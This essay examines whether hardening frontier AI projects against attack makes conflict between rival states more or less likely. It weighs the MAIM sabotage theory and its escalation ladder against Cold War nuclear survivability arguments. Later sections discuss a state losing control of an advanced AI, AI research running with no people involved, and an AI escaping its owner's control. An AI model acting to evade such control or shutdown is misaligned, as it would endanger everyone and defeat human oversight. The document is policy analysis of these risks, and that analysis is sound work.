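# Does Hardening AI Projects Against Attack Stabilize or Destabilize Deterrence?

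## Background: threats to AI projects and ways of protecting them

Hardening an AI project means making it harder to damage or disrupt by burying or armouring its buildings, defending them with interceptors, duplicating what an attacker might destroy, or securing its computers against intruders. Governments have long protected missiles and nuclear plants in these ways. AI projects have become candidates for the same protection because some analysts expect that the first country with a sufficiently advanced system could dominate the others. A government that believes a rival could do this has a reason to disrupt the rival's work while it still can.

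Suppose one state is building a very powerful AI system and starts to protect it from a rival that can disrupt the work. The protection could make an attack less likely, because an attack would now achieve less, or more likely, because the rival can see that it is losing its chance to disrupt the project.

The rival may not want to attack. In a chapter on such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, points out that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first while they follow closely behind and rely on spying. Physical attacks on data centres have already happened, however. Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, as Balents (2026) reports in *The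 Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*. But Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it, not trying to hold back anyone's AI research.

### Denial, punishment, prevention and preemption

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a government might put enough air defence around a data centre to stop most missiles, in the hope that nobody will fire them. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. The same government might leave the data centre exposed and announce that it would answer any attack by bombing the attacker's power stations.

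Hardening is a form of deterrence by denial. The protection is in place whatever the rival does, so it doesn't depend on the rival believing a government's threat, but the builder has to spend money in advance and often accept slower research. Threatening punishment costs less, but the threat is harder to believe. It is credible as a response to a large bombing raid on a nuclear-armed country, and much less so as a response to a small or deniable act. The victim also has to identify the attacker. If a rival corrupts a training run or bribes an engineer, the victim may never learn who did it, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

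Denial works only when attackers would lose a lot by trying, a weakness that Mueller puts in a footnote but that matters a good deal for AI. An army that fails to take a city has lost soldiers and equipment, whereas hackers who can't get into a network have lost only some time and can try again the following week. When attackers lose almost nothing by trying, even a very small chance of success may make an attempt worthwhile.

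The other pair of terms, preventive and preemptive, describes why an attacker strikes when it does. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be more dangerous or better protected later. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the classic case. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack, as Israel did when it struck Egypt in 1967. *Striking First*, a RAND study of both (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), describes prevention as choosing to fight sooner rather than later, and preemption as choosing to strike first rather than second. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually forbids preventive ones, though some legal scholars would make an exception for a state about to lose its ability to forestall a threat.

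*Striking First* also says that a rival's new defenses, like its new weapons, can make a state prefer to fight sooner. A state may therefore launch a preventive attack to act before its rival's defenses are in place.

An attack on an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive. The rival would be worried about what the builder could do with the system once it works, not about an imminent attack.

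### What an attacker could hit, and what would protect it

A frontier AI project builds a model at the limit of current ability, largely by running a very long computation. Developers run huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The chips sit in data centres, and the leading ones can now draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

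Data centres on this scale are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat that they need rows of large chillers. Epoch AI's analysts measure these chillers in satellite pictures to work out a site's power, as *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the largest sites are also too big and too hot to put underground easily. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a bunker dug for this year's data centre would be far too small for the one after next.

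The remaining options are active defence and duplication, but duplication is expensive. Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, about $30 billion of it for computing hardware. At that rate, a spare copy of New Carlisle as it stands today would cost roughly $45 billion. A developer without a spare would wait a long time for a replacement. At the sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

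An attacker can stop the chips without hitting them by cutting off their electricity or cooling. The chillers, substations and power lines are mostly in the open. Spare transformers, a second grid connection and on-site generators do more to keep power and cooling running than concrete around the server halls would.

Model weights are files, so a developer can cheaply keep copies in several places to avoid losing them to a bomb, but each extra copy gives thieves another target. Weights therefore need a different kind of hardening, computer security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites for running finished models under threat from hostile states. Engineers would divide the systems into strict compartments, join them with hardware links that carry data in only one direction, and check mathematically that the design works as intended. *Accelerating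 AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for governments to fund research on remaining gaps, including tampering in the hardware supply chain and side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Similar precautions help protect the networks that connect chips during training, where an intruder could ruin months of work without stealing anything, but none of these measures would stop a drone attack.

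Mueller includes researchers and even investors among the possible targets, and notes that making a target "harder" requires different measures for a data centre facing a missile, software facing a hacker, and an employee facing assassination or a bribe. Guards help protect employees from assassination, and vetting helps prevent bribery. AI projects also depend on the foundries that make their chips. Hendrycks and Khoja judge that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Projects can guard against this with stockpiles and second suppliers.

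An AI project has so many parts that protecting only some of them may help very little, because an attacker can pick whichever part is left exposed. Analysts disagree about how exposed the leading projects are today. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and think that a developer that closed all the gaps would lose much of its competitive speed. Mueller thinks that the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack effectively.

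Both can be right, because a sector and a project are different targets. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and crippling an industry spread that widely would take a long campaign. A single project can be much more concentrated, and even a training run that decided the race could fit on one campus. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimated that two sites then under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion, would each hold the equivalent of about 5 million when complete.

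### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence on this exposure. They called the theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence here means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

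According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone, including those rivals, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case. Since frontier projects are easy to disrupt, the threat of sabotage is credible, and a state that understands this should hesitate to bid for dominance at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the great powers were already drifting into this situation, and that the task was to make it orderly.

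Much of the order was to come from an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps that each side would understand in advance. The first step is espionage, by which a state learns how far its rival has got. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders degrade the rival's training runs in ways that may pass for ordinary failure. If the project continues, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks that do obvious damage, for instance to a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is physical strikes on the data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected to be unnecessary in most circumstances. The last is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI. Each kind of hardening blocks particular steps. Good computer security, for example, hinders the early ones but doesn't protect a data centre from a missile.

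They added some conditions meant to keep the arrangement stable. States should be able to see into one another's data centres, and should build their own far from cities so that a strike would kill few people and be less likely to start a larger war.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still devastate the other after absorbing a first strike. But while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, MAIM threatens to disable the project itself before it succeeds, whether or not the builder has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", and it also doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. In the terms used above, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the builder is supposed to give up a project that would never be completed. Only the top of the escalation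 ladder is punishment. A builder who hardens a project is also practising denial, against the saboteur, so the two policies work directly against each other.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state which halts its project under threat loes about as much as one which continues and suffers the sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined builder would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. That is a fair answer, but Hendrycks and Khoja are claiming only that projects would be slower and more cautious, while the term "assured malfunction" suggests that there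 would be none.

The word "mutual" also needs qualification, because rivals may have very unequal amounts to lose. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. Mueller remarks that a state losing the race might gladly give up a less valuable asset if its opponent lost a more valuable one.

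Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of MAIM would count as prevention under the definitions in *Striking First*. The distinction matters because the law treats preemption and prevention very differently. Calling MAIM preemption fits their view that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make a rival's sabotage of the project self-defence. A government that did not share this view would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its companies.

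Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a more resilient AI sector would help deter conflict on the way to AGI, meaning AI at about human level across most tasks. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation, and that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

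## Why survivable nuclear forces are thought to prevent a first strike

In the late 1950s, American strategists, several of them at RAND, concluded that protecting nuclear weapons from attack makes war less likely, even when the weapons belong to the enemy. The Cold War precedent that inspired Frelinger and Mueller rests on this argument.

In the 1950s, many people thought that nuclear deterrence was automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the Americans kept each bomber at a separate site, in a shelter that would survive unless it was inside the bomb crater, he put its chance of surviving a large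 missile attack at about one in a million. A country deters a first strike with the forces that would survive it, and in Rovere's example the Americans would almost certainly have none left.

Wohlstetter compared two sides whose weapons would not survive a first strike to gunfighters in a Western. Whoever shoots first lives, so waiting is extremely risky. But if both sides could retaliate after being hit, neither could save itself by striking first.

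Survival was only one of six requirements on his list. A retaliatory force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past fighters and interceptors, and destroy their targets despite any shelters. Missile submarines, for example, were very likely to survive an attack but hard to send orders to, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

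### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked how two sides that both prefer peace could end up fighting. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which Schelling (1980) turns the story into a small game.

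Peace is worth 1 to each side. If both attack at once, each gets 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and *h* is less than 1, so neither side would attack if it were sure the other would not. But each side sees some probability *P* that the other will attack anyway, through error or irrationality or because it secretly prefers war. Attacking then has an expected value of (1 − *P*)*h*, and waiting has an expected value of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

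If *h* is 0.9, a peaceful state will attack once it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to attack. If *h* is 0.1, that threshold rises to 90%. Protecting retaliatory forces lowers *h*, because a surprise attack is worth much less if the victim can still hit back.

In this game, the two sides' fears don't feed on each other, although Schelling had suspected they would. If both sides can see the two probabilities and neither is above the threshold, both hold back, and each knows that the other has no reason to panic. But the fears compound when the sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A worried government will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch at a false alarm, and this gives the other government a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Survivable weapons help here too, because their commanders can wait until they are sure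 an attack is real.

A state with no plans to strike first should therefore want its enemy's weapons to be safe. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. He even doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with undetectable submarines. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, observes that early writers on arms control rarely went that far in public. But *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and Morton Halperin, uses the same reasoning. It calls the advantage of striking first the "most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons" and urges enemies to cooperate in reducing that advantage, whether or not they also reduce the number of weapons.

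One of the argument's three premises is that the protection covers the means of retaliation. Armouring a steel mill, for example, does nothing to deter a first strike on missiles.

Deterrence also depends on both sides knowing that the force would survive. This can be hard to establish, because the best protection is often concealment, and inspectors who could confirm that the missiles were there would also learn where to target them.

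The remaining premise is that a force's ability to survive doesn't in itself threaten the other side. Schelling's ideal weapon was too inaccurate to hit the enemy's missiles and too well protected for the enemy to destroy. It could devastate cities in revenge, but its owner would gain nothing by firing it first. Wohlstetter, by contrast, worried about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was preparing to put in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and apparently without bomb-resistant shelters. Such missiles were unlikely to survive long enough to retaliate but could do great damage in a surprise attack, so the Soviets might reasonably conclude that the Americans meant to strike first.

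### A worked missile exchange

Suppose two countries each have 200 missiles in underground silos, and each missile carries five warheads that can hit separate targets. If one country strikes first and sends two warheads at every enemy silo, it uses 400 warheads, or 80 missiles.

If one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8, a silo survives both warheads with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the victim has about 8 missiles left. If the victim has hardened its silos so that the probability is only 0.3, each silo survives with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 98 missiles are left. The attacker could also send more than two warheads at each silo:

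| Warheads sent at each silo | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left, unhardened silos | Victim's missiles left, hardened silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 8 | 98 |
| 3 | 80 | about 2 | 69 |
| 4 | 40 | probably none | 48 |
| 5 | 0 | almost certainly none | 34 |

An attacker that fired three warheads at each unhardened silo could expect to face about eight warheads in return and would still have 80 missiles. A government that was convinced war was coming might take that chance. If the silos were hardened, the attacker could fire everything it had and still face about 168 warheads. These estimates also overstate how many silos the attack would destroy, because they assume that each warhead fails independently. If the first warhead misses a silo because of a guidance error that all the missiles share, the second will probably miss too.

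Even against hardened silos, an attacker whose missiles each carry five warheads can send two warheads at every silo and destroy 102 missiles while using only 80 of its own. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 400 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. Sending one missile at each silo would use up its whole force and still leave the victim with 40 missiles, even if the silos were not hardened. Many arms controllers therefore came to see land-based missiles with several warheads as especially dangerous.

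Having more missiles can also protect a force. Schelling supposed that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's, and that the victim needs 100 survivors to deter an attack. An attacker would then need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. On these assumptions, two large arsenals are more stable than two small ones, though he thought the example too specialised to be a strong case for arms races. Adding weapons can also be a very expensive way to protect a force. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it.

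How much this matters depends on how many surviving weapons are enough to deter. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, so a few bombs might not deter its leaders in a desperate moment. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. If Bundy was right, the 8 missiles in the unhardened silos would deter almost anyone, and the other 90 would add little.

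### Protecting cities instead of weapons

An interceptor that guards a missile silo helps its owner retaliate. But many strategists came to believe that the same interceptor beside a city makes it less dangerous for its owner to strike first, because it protects the owner from retaliation.

Suppose the attacker in the example has 100 interceptors around its cities, each able to stop one warhead. If the victim's silos are unhardened, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves it with only 40 warheads, and the interceptors could stop them all. If the victim had instead struck first with its full 1,000 warheads, the interceptors could have stopped only 100. City defences are therefore worth most to the side that attacks first. They also work best against a victim that hasn't protected its missiles, since the 490 warheads left in hardened silos would overwhelm them. Whether an AI project is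 more like a silo or a city defence is a separate question.

Civil defence can have a similar effect. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton bombs could kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. An attacker would need about 60 if the city had good blast shelters, and might need more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock. He still thought cities worth defending, because a war could start by accident, and defences might then mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million.

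In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have one site to protect its capital and another to protect a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*. Two years later they cut this to one site each. The Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976, within months of finishing it. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. It is hard to classify that site as a defense of either the population or the ability to retaliate, because Moscow contained both millions of civilians and the people who would order the retaliation, but 100 interceptors could not have saved the city from a full American attack.

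According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, the Soviet negotiators had wanted to discuss only defences. The Americans insisted on starting on offensive weapons too. The two are hard to separate, because a country that faces new defences can add warheads to get through them. Partly to do this, the United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, which also made first strikes on silos more rewarding.

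President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty on 13 June 2002, and builders broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush wanted protection against small attacks by states such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide warhead and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

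But the withdrawal didn't set off a race to build larger arsenals. Bush and Putin had agreed on large cuts a few weeks earlier, and the New START treaty of 2010 cut them further. The American system had only 44 interceptors at the end of 2017, far too few to stop a Russian retaliation, so this period is a poor test of what strong city defences would do. Russia seems to have been reacting to what the system might become. A national shield like the one President Trump ordered in January 2025 would be a better test, because it is meant to stop attacks by major powers as well.

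### Doubts about stable nuclear deterrence

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy, because accurate guidance has made hardening less effective and better sensors have made concealment less effective. ("Counterforce" means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons.) In the worked example, if better accuracy raised the chance of destroying a hardened silo from 0.3 back to 0.8, the victim would lose all 90 missiles that hardening had saved. In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range nuclear weapon.

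Their critics reply that no president would stake American cities on such a model. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because even a few surviving warheads would be a catastrophe. The target country can also respond. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that China could preserve its ability to retaliate, and that American attempts to remove that ability would make a crisis more dangerous. China has since built more than 300 new silos, which fits their view that a rival can respond but may also mean that Chinese leaders had begun to doubt their old force would survive.

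Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that the superpowers never accepted their vulnerability to each other. He says they thought the nuclear balance could shift and competed to shift it even while they negotiated. Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) gives similar evidence. President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, but he wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe in the core principles of stability. After the treaty, the United States spent enormous sums on weapons suited to counterforce, such as the MX and Trident D-5 missiles. Jervis and other defenders of the older view have answered that mutual vulnerability was a fact whether or not leaders liked it. A government can buy counterforce weapons and still be afraid to use them. The absence of a first strike doesn't settle the dispute, since the superpowers may never have wanted to launch one.

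Gavin also questions how often the fear of surprise attack has caused wars. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans tactically, but it followed months of American demands that both governments knew might lead to war. Most historians now think that deliberate political choices did more to cause the First World War than the timetables for mobilising armies did. If so, survivable forces address a fairly rare cause of war.

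Survivable Soviet missiles also created a problem for the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The safer the Soviet missiles were, the harder it was to believe that an American president would start a nuclear war over Germany. Jervis quotes the strategist Colin Gray's conclusion that the country "cannot afford the crisis stability that precludes first use of strategic nuclear weapons". Jervis replies that a war in Europe could escalate without anyone intending it, and that this danger would deter the Soviets however well they had protected their missiles. He may be right, but if so, Europe's safety depends on a risk of nuclear war that nobody fully controls.

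Jervis also points out that the early theory said little about how much states expect peace to be worth. In Schelling's game, peace is always worth 1. A state that expects to be much worse off if it does nothing may value peace at less than *h*, and it would then attack even if it were certain the other side never would. Assurances that nobody is planning a surprise attack would not stop it, but protection that made its attack likely to fail still could.

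## Does the nuclear argument carry over to AI projects?

Schelling's ideal missile could punish an attacker but gave its owner no reason to start a war, so even an enemy could want it to survive. A government finds it harder to want a rival's AI project to survive, because it fears the system that the project will produce. Protecting the project makes it more likely to produce that system.

### What the protection covers

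If a missile attack destroyed every American data centre, the United States could still retaliate with its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Unlike missile silos, data centres are not part of the force that deters a nuclear attack, so hardening them adds little to the country's ability to strike back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a fortified AI project to a missile defence. Burying a data centre or surrounding it with interceptors keeps a rival from disabling the project, as a missile shield over Moscow or Washington would have kept the other side from retaliating. They warn that even rumours of fortification can frighten a rival, and they want states to reach an understanding against fortifying AI projects.

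The nuclear comparison is accurate about what the rival would lose but less accurate about what the builder would gain. City defences make it safer for their owner to start a nuclear war, but a bunker around a data centre doesn't protect cities from retaliation. Mueller observes that most measures for protecting AI give their owner little offensive power. The threat comes from the system in training, which might one day help to design a missile defence.

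The silo comparison could become more accurate if armed forces come to depend on AI to detect attacks, defend their networks or pass on orders. The data centres that run those systems would then be part of the means of retaliation, and a rival with no plans to strike first should want them to survive. But this would justify protecting the sites that run finished military systems, not the campuses that train the next model.

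### A danger that grows with time

A missile will be about as dangerous next year as it is now, and it stays in its silo until somebody orders a launch. An AI project, however, exists to build a more powerful system than anyone has had before. If a rival is right to fear that system, the builder becomes more threatening just by continuing to work.

How much a lead matters depends on the pace of progress. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure AI capability. If it doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If automated research made it double every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an intelligence recursion could have a similar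 effect, carrying one country to superintelligence and leaving the others far behind.

RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive more gradually, through many small steps and in some fields well before others. Even a brilliant discovery would often take years to matter, because people have to validate it and build factories to use it. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could come to dominate the rest, and a hardened AI project would resemble any other well-protected industry.

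Mazarr's argument about factories is convincing for weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, which need no production line. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that rivals stay close in capability. In the example above, capability rises smoothly in both countries, but the gap still becomes enormous if the pace is fast enough.

A rival may also fear that the builder will lose control of its system. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence worked partly because nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and they doubt that the same is true of advanced AI. Hardening could make an accident worse for other countries, because they would find it harder to shut down a dangerous system in buried or scattered data centres if its owner could not or would not do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion for this reason. The argument for survivable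 missiles doesn't address this fear, because it assumes that governments control what their weapons do.

### What each side can see

Protection can't discourage an attacker who doesn't know about it. Satellites can photograph a bunker or an air-defence battery, but outsiders can't see good computer security, and an owner who demonstrated it would show intruders what they had to get past.

An enemy facing missile submarines needs to know only that some of them would survive an attack and could fire. A government facing a rival's AI project needs to know more than whether the project would survive. It also has to judge how capable the system is and how quickly it is improving, which can't be seen from outside a building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) presents this difficulty as a weakness of MAIM, since states can't sabotage a dangerous project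 in time if they can't tell that it is dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney make a broader comparison, testing MAIM against seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence. They judge that it fails four: a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, and an enemy who understands the other six conditions. They consider it uncertain whether MAIM meets the remaining three, which are retaliatory forces that survive, retaliation that gets through, and weapons that stay under control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are tests for a threat of retaliation, which MAIM is not. Their reply deals well with attribution but not with visibility, which a saboteur needs at least as much as a retaliator does.

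Concealment therefore has a different effect on AI than on missiles. Hiding submarines makes a surprise attack pointless for both sides, whereas hiding an AI project leaves the rival guessing about what it most wants to know. In a 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They blamed the standing threat to attack, but concealment would hardly make the watching calmer. Under Mazarr's own plan, the United States would be transparent about its posture and also hide parts of its AI infrastructure.

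### The case for leaving projects exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja think that everyone is safer when rivals can see and disrupt one another's projects. A government that can slow a project with a cyberattack doesn't have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war. If a builder refused to negotiate and then hardened its project, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions.

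An anonymous commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article wants states to keep their projects mutually vulnerable even if developers learn to train models with less computing power, or at scattered sites that are harder to hit. Governments would then have to maintain that vulnerability on purpose.

Mueller doubts that the United States could easily leave enough of its AI sector vulnerable to reassure China. The sector's size and many private owners would make this difficult, both physically and politically. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent bad behaviour. This was simple with nuclear weapons because a few warheads could destroy so much. Being able to delay an AI project by three months through sabotage might not reassure a rival.

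Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want developers to secure model weights so that terrorists can't steal them. Many measures that keep terrorists out would also obstruct a foreign intelligence service, though a large state has more ways to get in. Their proposals thus require a good deal of computer security, and the case for leaving projects exposed applies mainly to bunkers, interceptors and secrecy.

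### The case for protecting them

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his account, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM would make first strikes an accepted policy tool. He proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

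The plan centres on resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal, harden, duplicate and actively defend its AI. It would also make society as a whole more resilient, with measures including better computer security, sturdier infrastructure and disaster recovery plans. Mazarr wants these measures to preserve the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished.

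The United States and China could still retaliate if they lost their data centres, so dispersing and hardening AI sites adds to deterrence by making an attack less likely to succeed, not by preserving the ability to retaliate. Society-wide protections may do more to calm a rival, because a country with secure networks, a robust power grid and well-protected nuclear forces has less to fear from another country's AI and so less reason to attack it. These protections are closer to the hardened silo in the nuclear analogy than a bunker around the AI project is.

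Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also combines the two kinds of protection, calling for both a more resilient AI sector and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down. This is a modest and sensible aim for the country that adopts it, but American countermeasures would not relieve China's fear of American AI. China would need countermeasures of its own. An anonymous critic, in *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), adds that Beijing might take American hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly.

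In his earlier chapter, Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" combines active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity, and can include attacking the rival's means of attack before it uses them. "Threaten and respond" relies on punishment. "Reassure and reward" is meant to make peace more attractive, perhaps by sharing technology or allowing inspections. States will mix these strategies, but some of their elements conflict. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

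Mueller nevertheless finds many resilience measures, such as keeping a spare transformer, attractive because they threaten nobody. The "preempt" half of the first strategy is much riskier, since a country that attacks its rival's missiles to protect its own data centres may start the war it was trying to avoid. He also expects resistance at home. Private companies may refuse to become less efficient for resilience, and the more a government values reaching AGI first, the more it will resent the delay these measures cause.

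### Whether superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a country that alone possessed superintelligence could escape nuclear retaliation. If it could, a rival might face something close to conquest, and protecting the project would remove one of the last ways to prevent this. The project would be much less frightening if the rival could still retaliate with its nuclear weapons.

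Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. They emphasize the speed of invention more than any particular weapon. A state with superhuman scientists could produce better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond, until one advance or a combination of them let it destroy its rivals safely.

The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of those the enemy fired. In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all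 of them would succeed only about 37% of the time.

Superintelligence might make each step more reliable. If each step worked 99.999% of the time, the same attack would succeed about 99% of the time. But the attacker would have to trust that figure without having tested it, and would risk losing its cities if the figure were wrong. The enemy could also make the attack harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or, in one suggestion that Fearon passes on, moving missile submarines into Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

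Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to build. A missile can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive by missile. He notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders despite efforts to stop them, and asks why a desperate state couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices. A country might also leave weapons on the seabed or send them into harbours on undersea drones. Fearon admits that the effort to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous.

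Economic growth would not solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength and skill can win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state can keep bidding if it cares more about the outcome.

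Fearon's argument is strongest against a leader who wants to be confident before attacking. It is weaker if superintelligence brings abilities that nobody has thought of. He concedes that nuclear deterrence could fail if AI could control the minds of commanders, but objects that no useful discussion is possible once people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Excluding such speculation is reasonable when making policy, but it doesn't show that such abilities won't appear. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems acting independently against human interests. Even if Fearon were right about everything else, a government that mainly feared an AI escaping its owner's control would still have a reason to sabotage the project.

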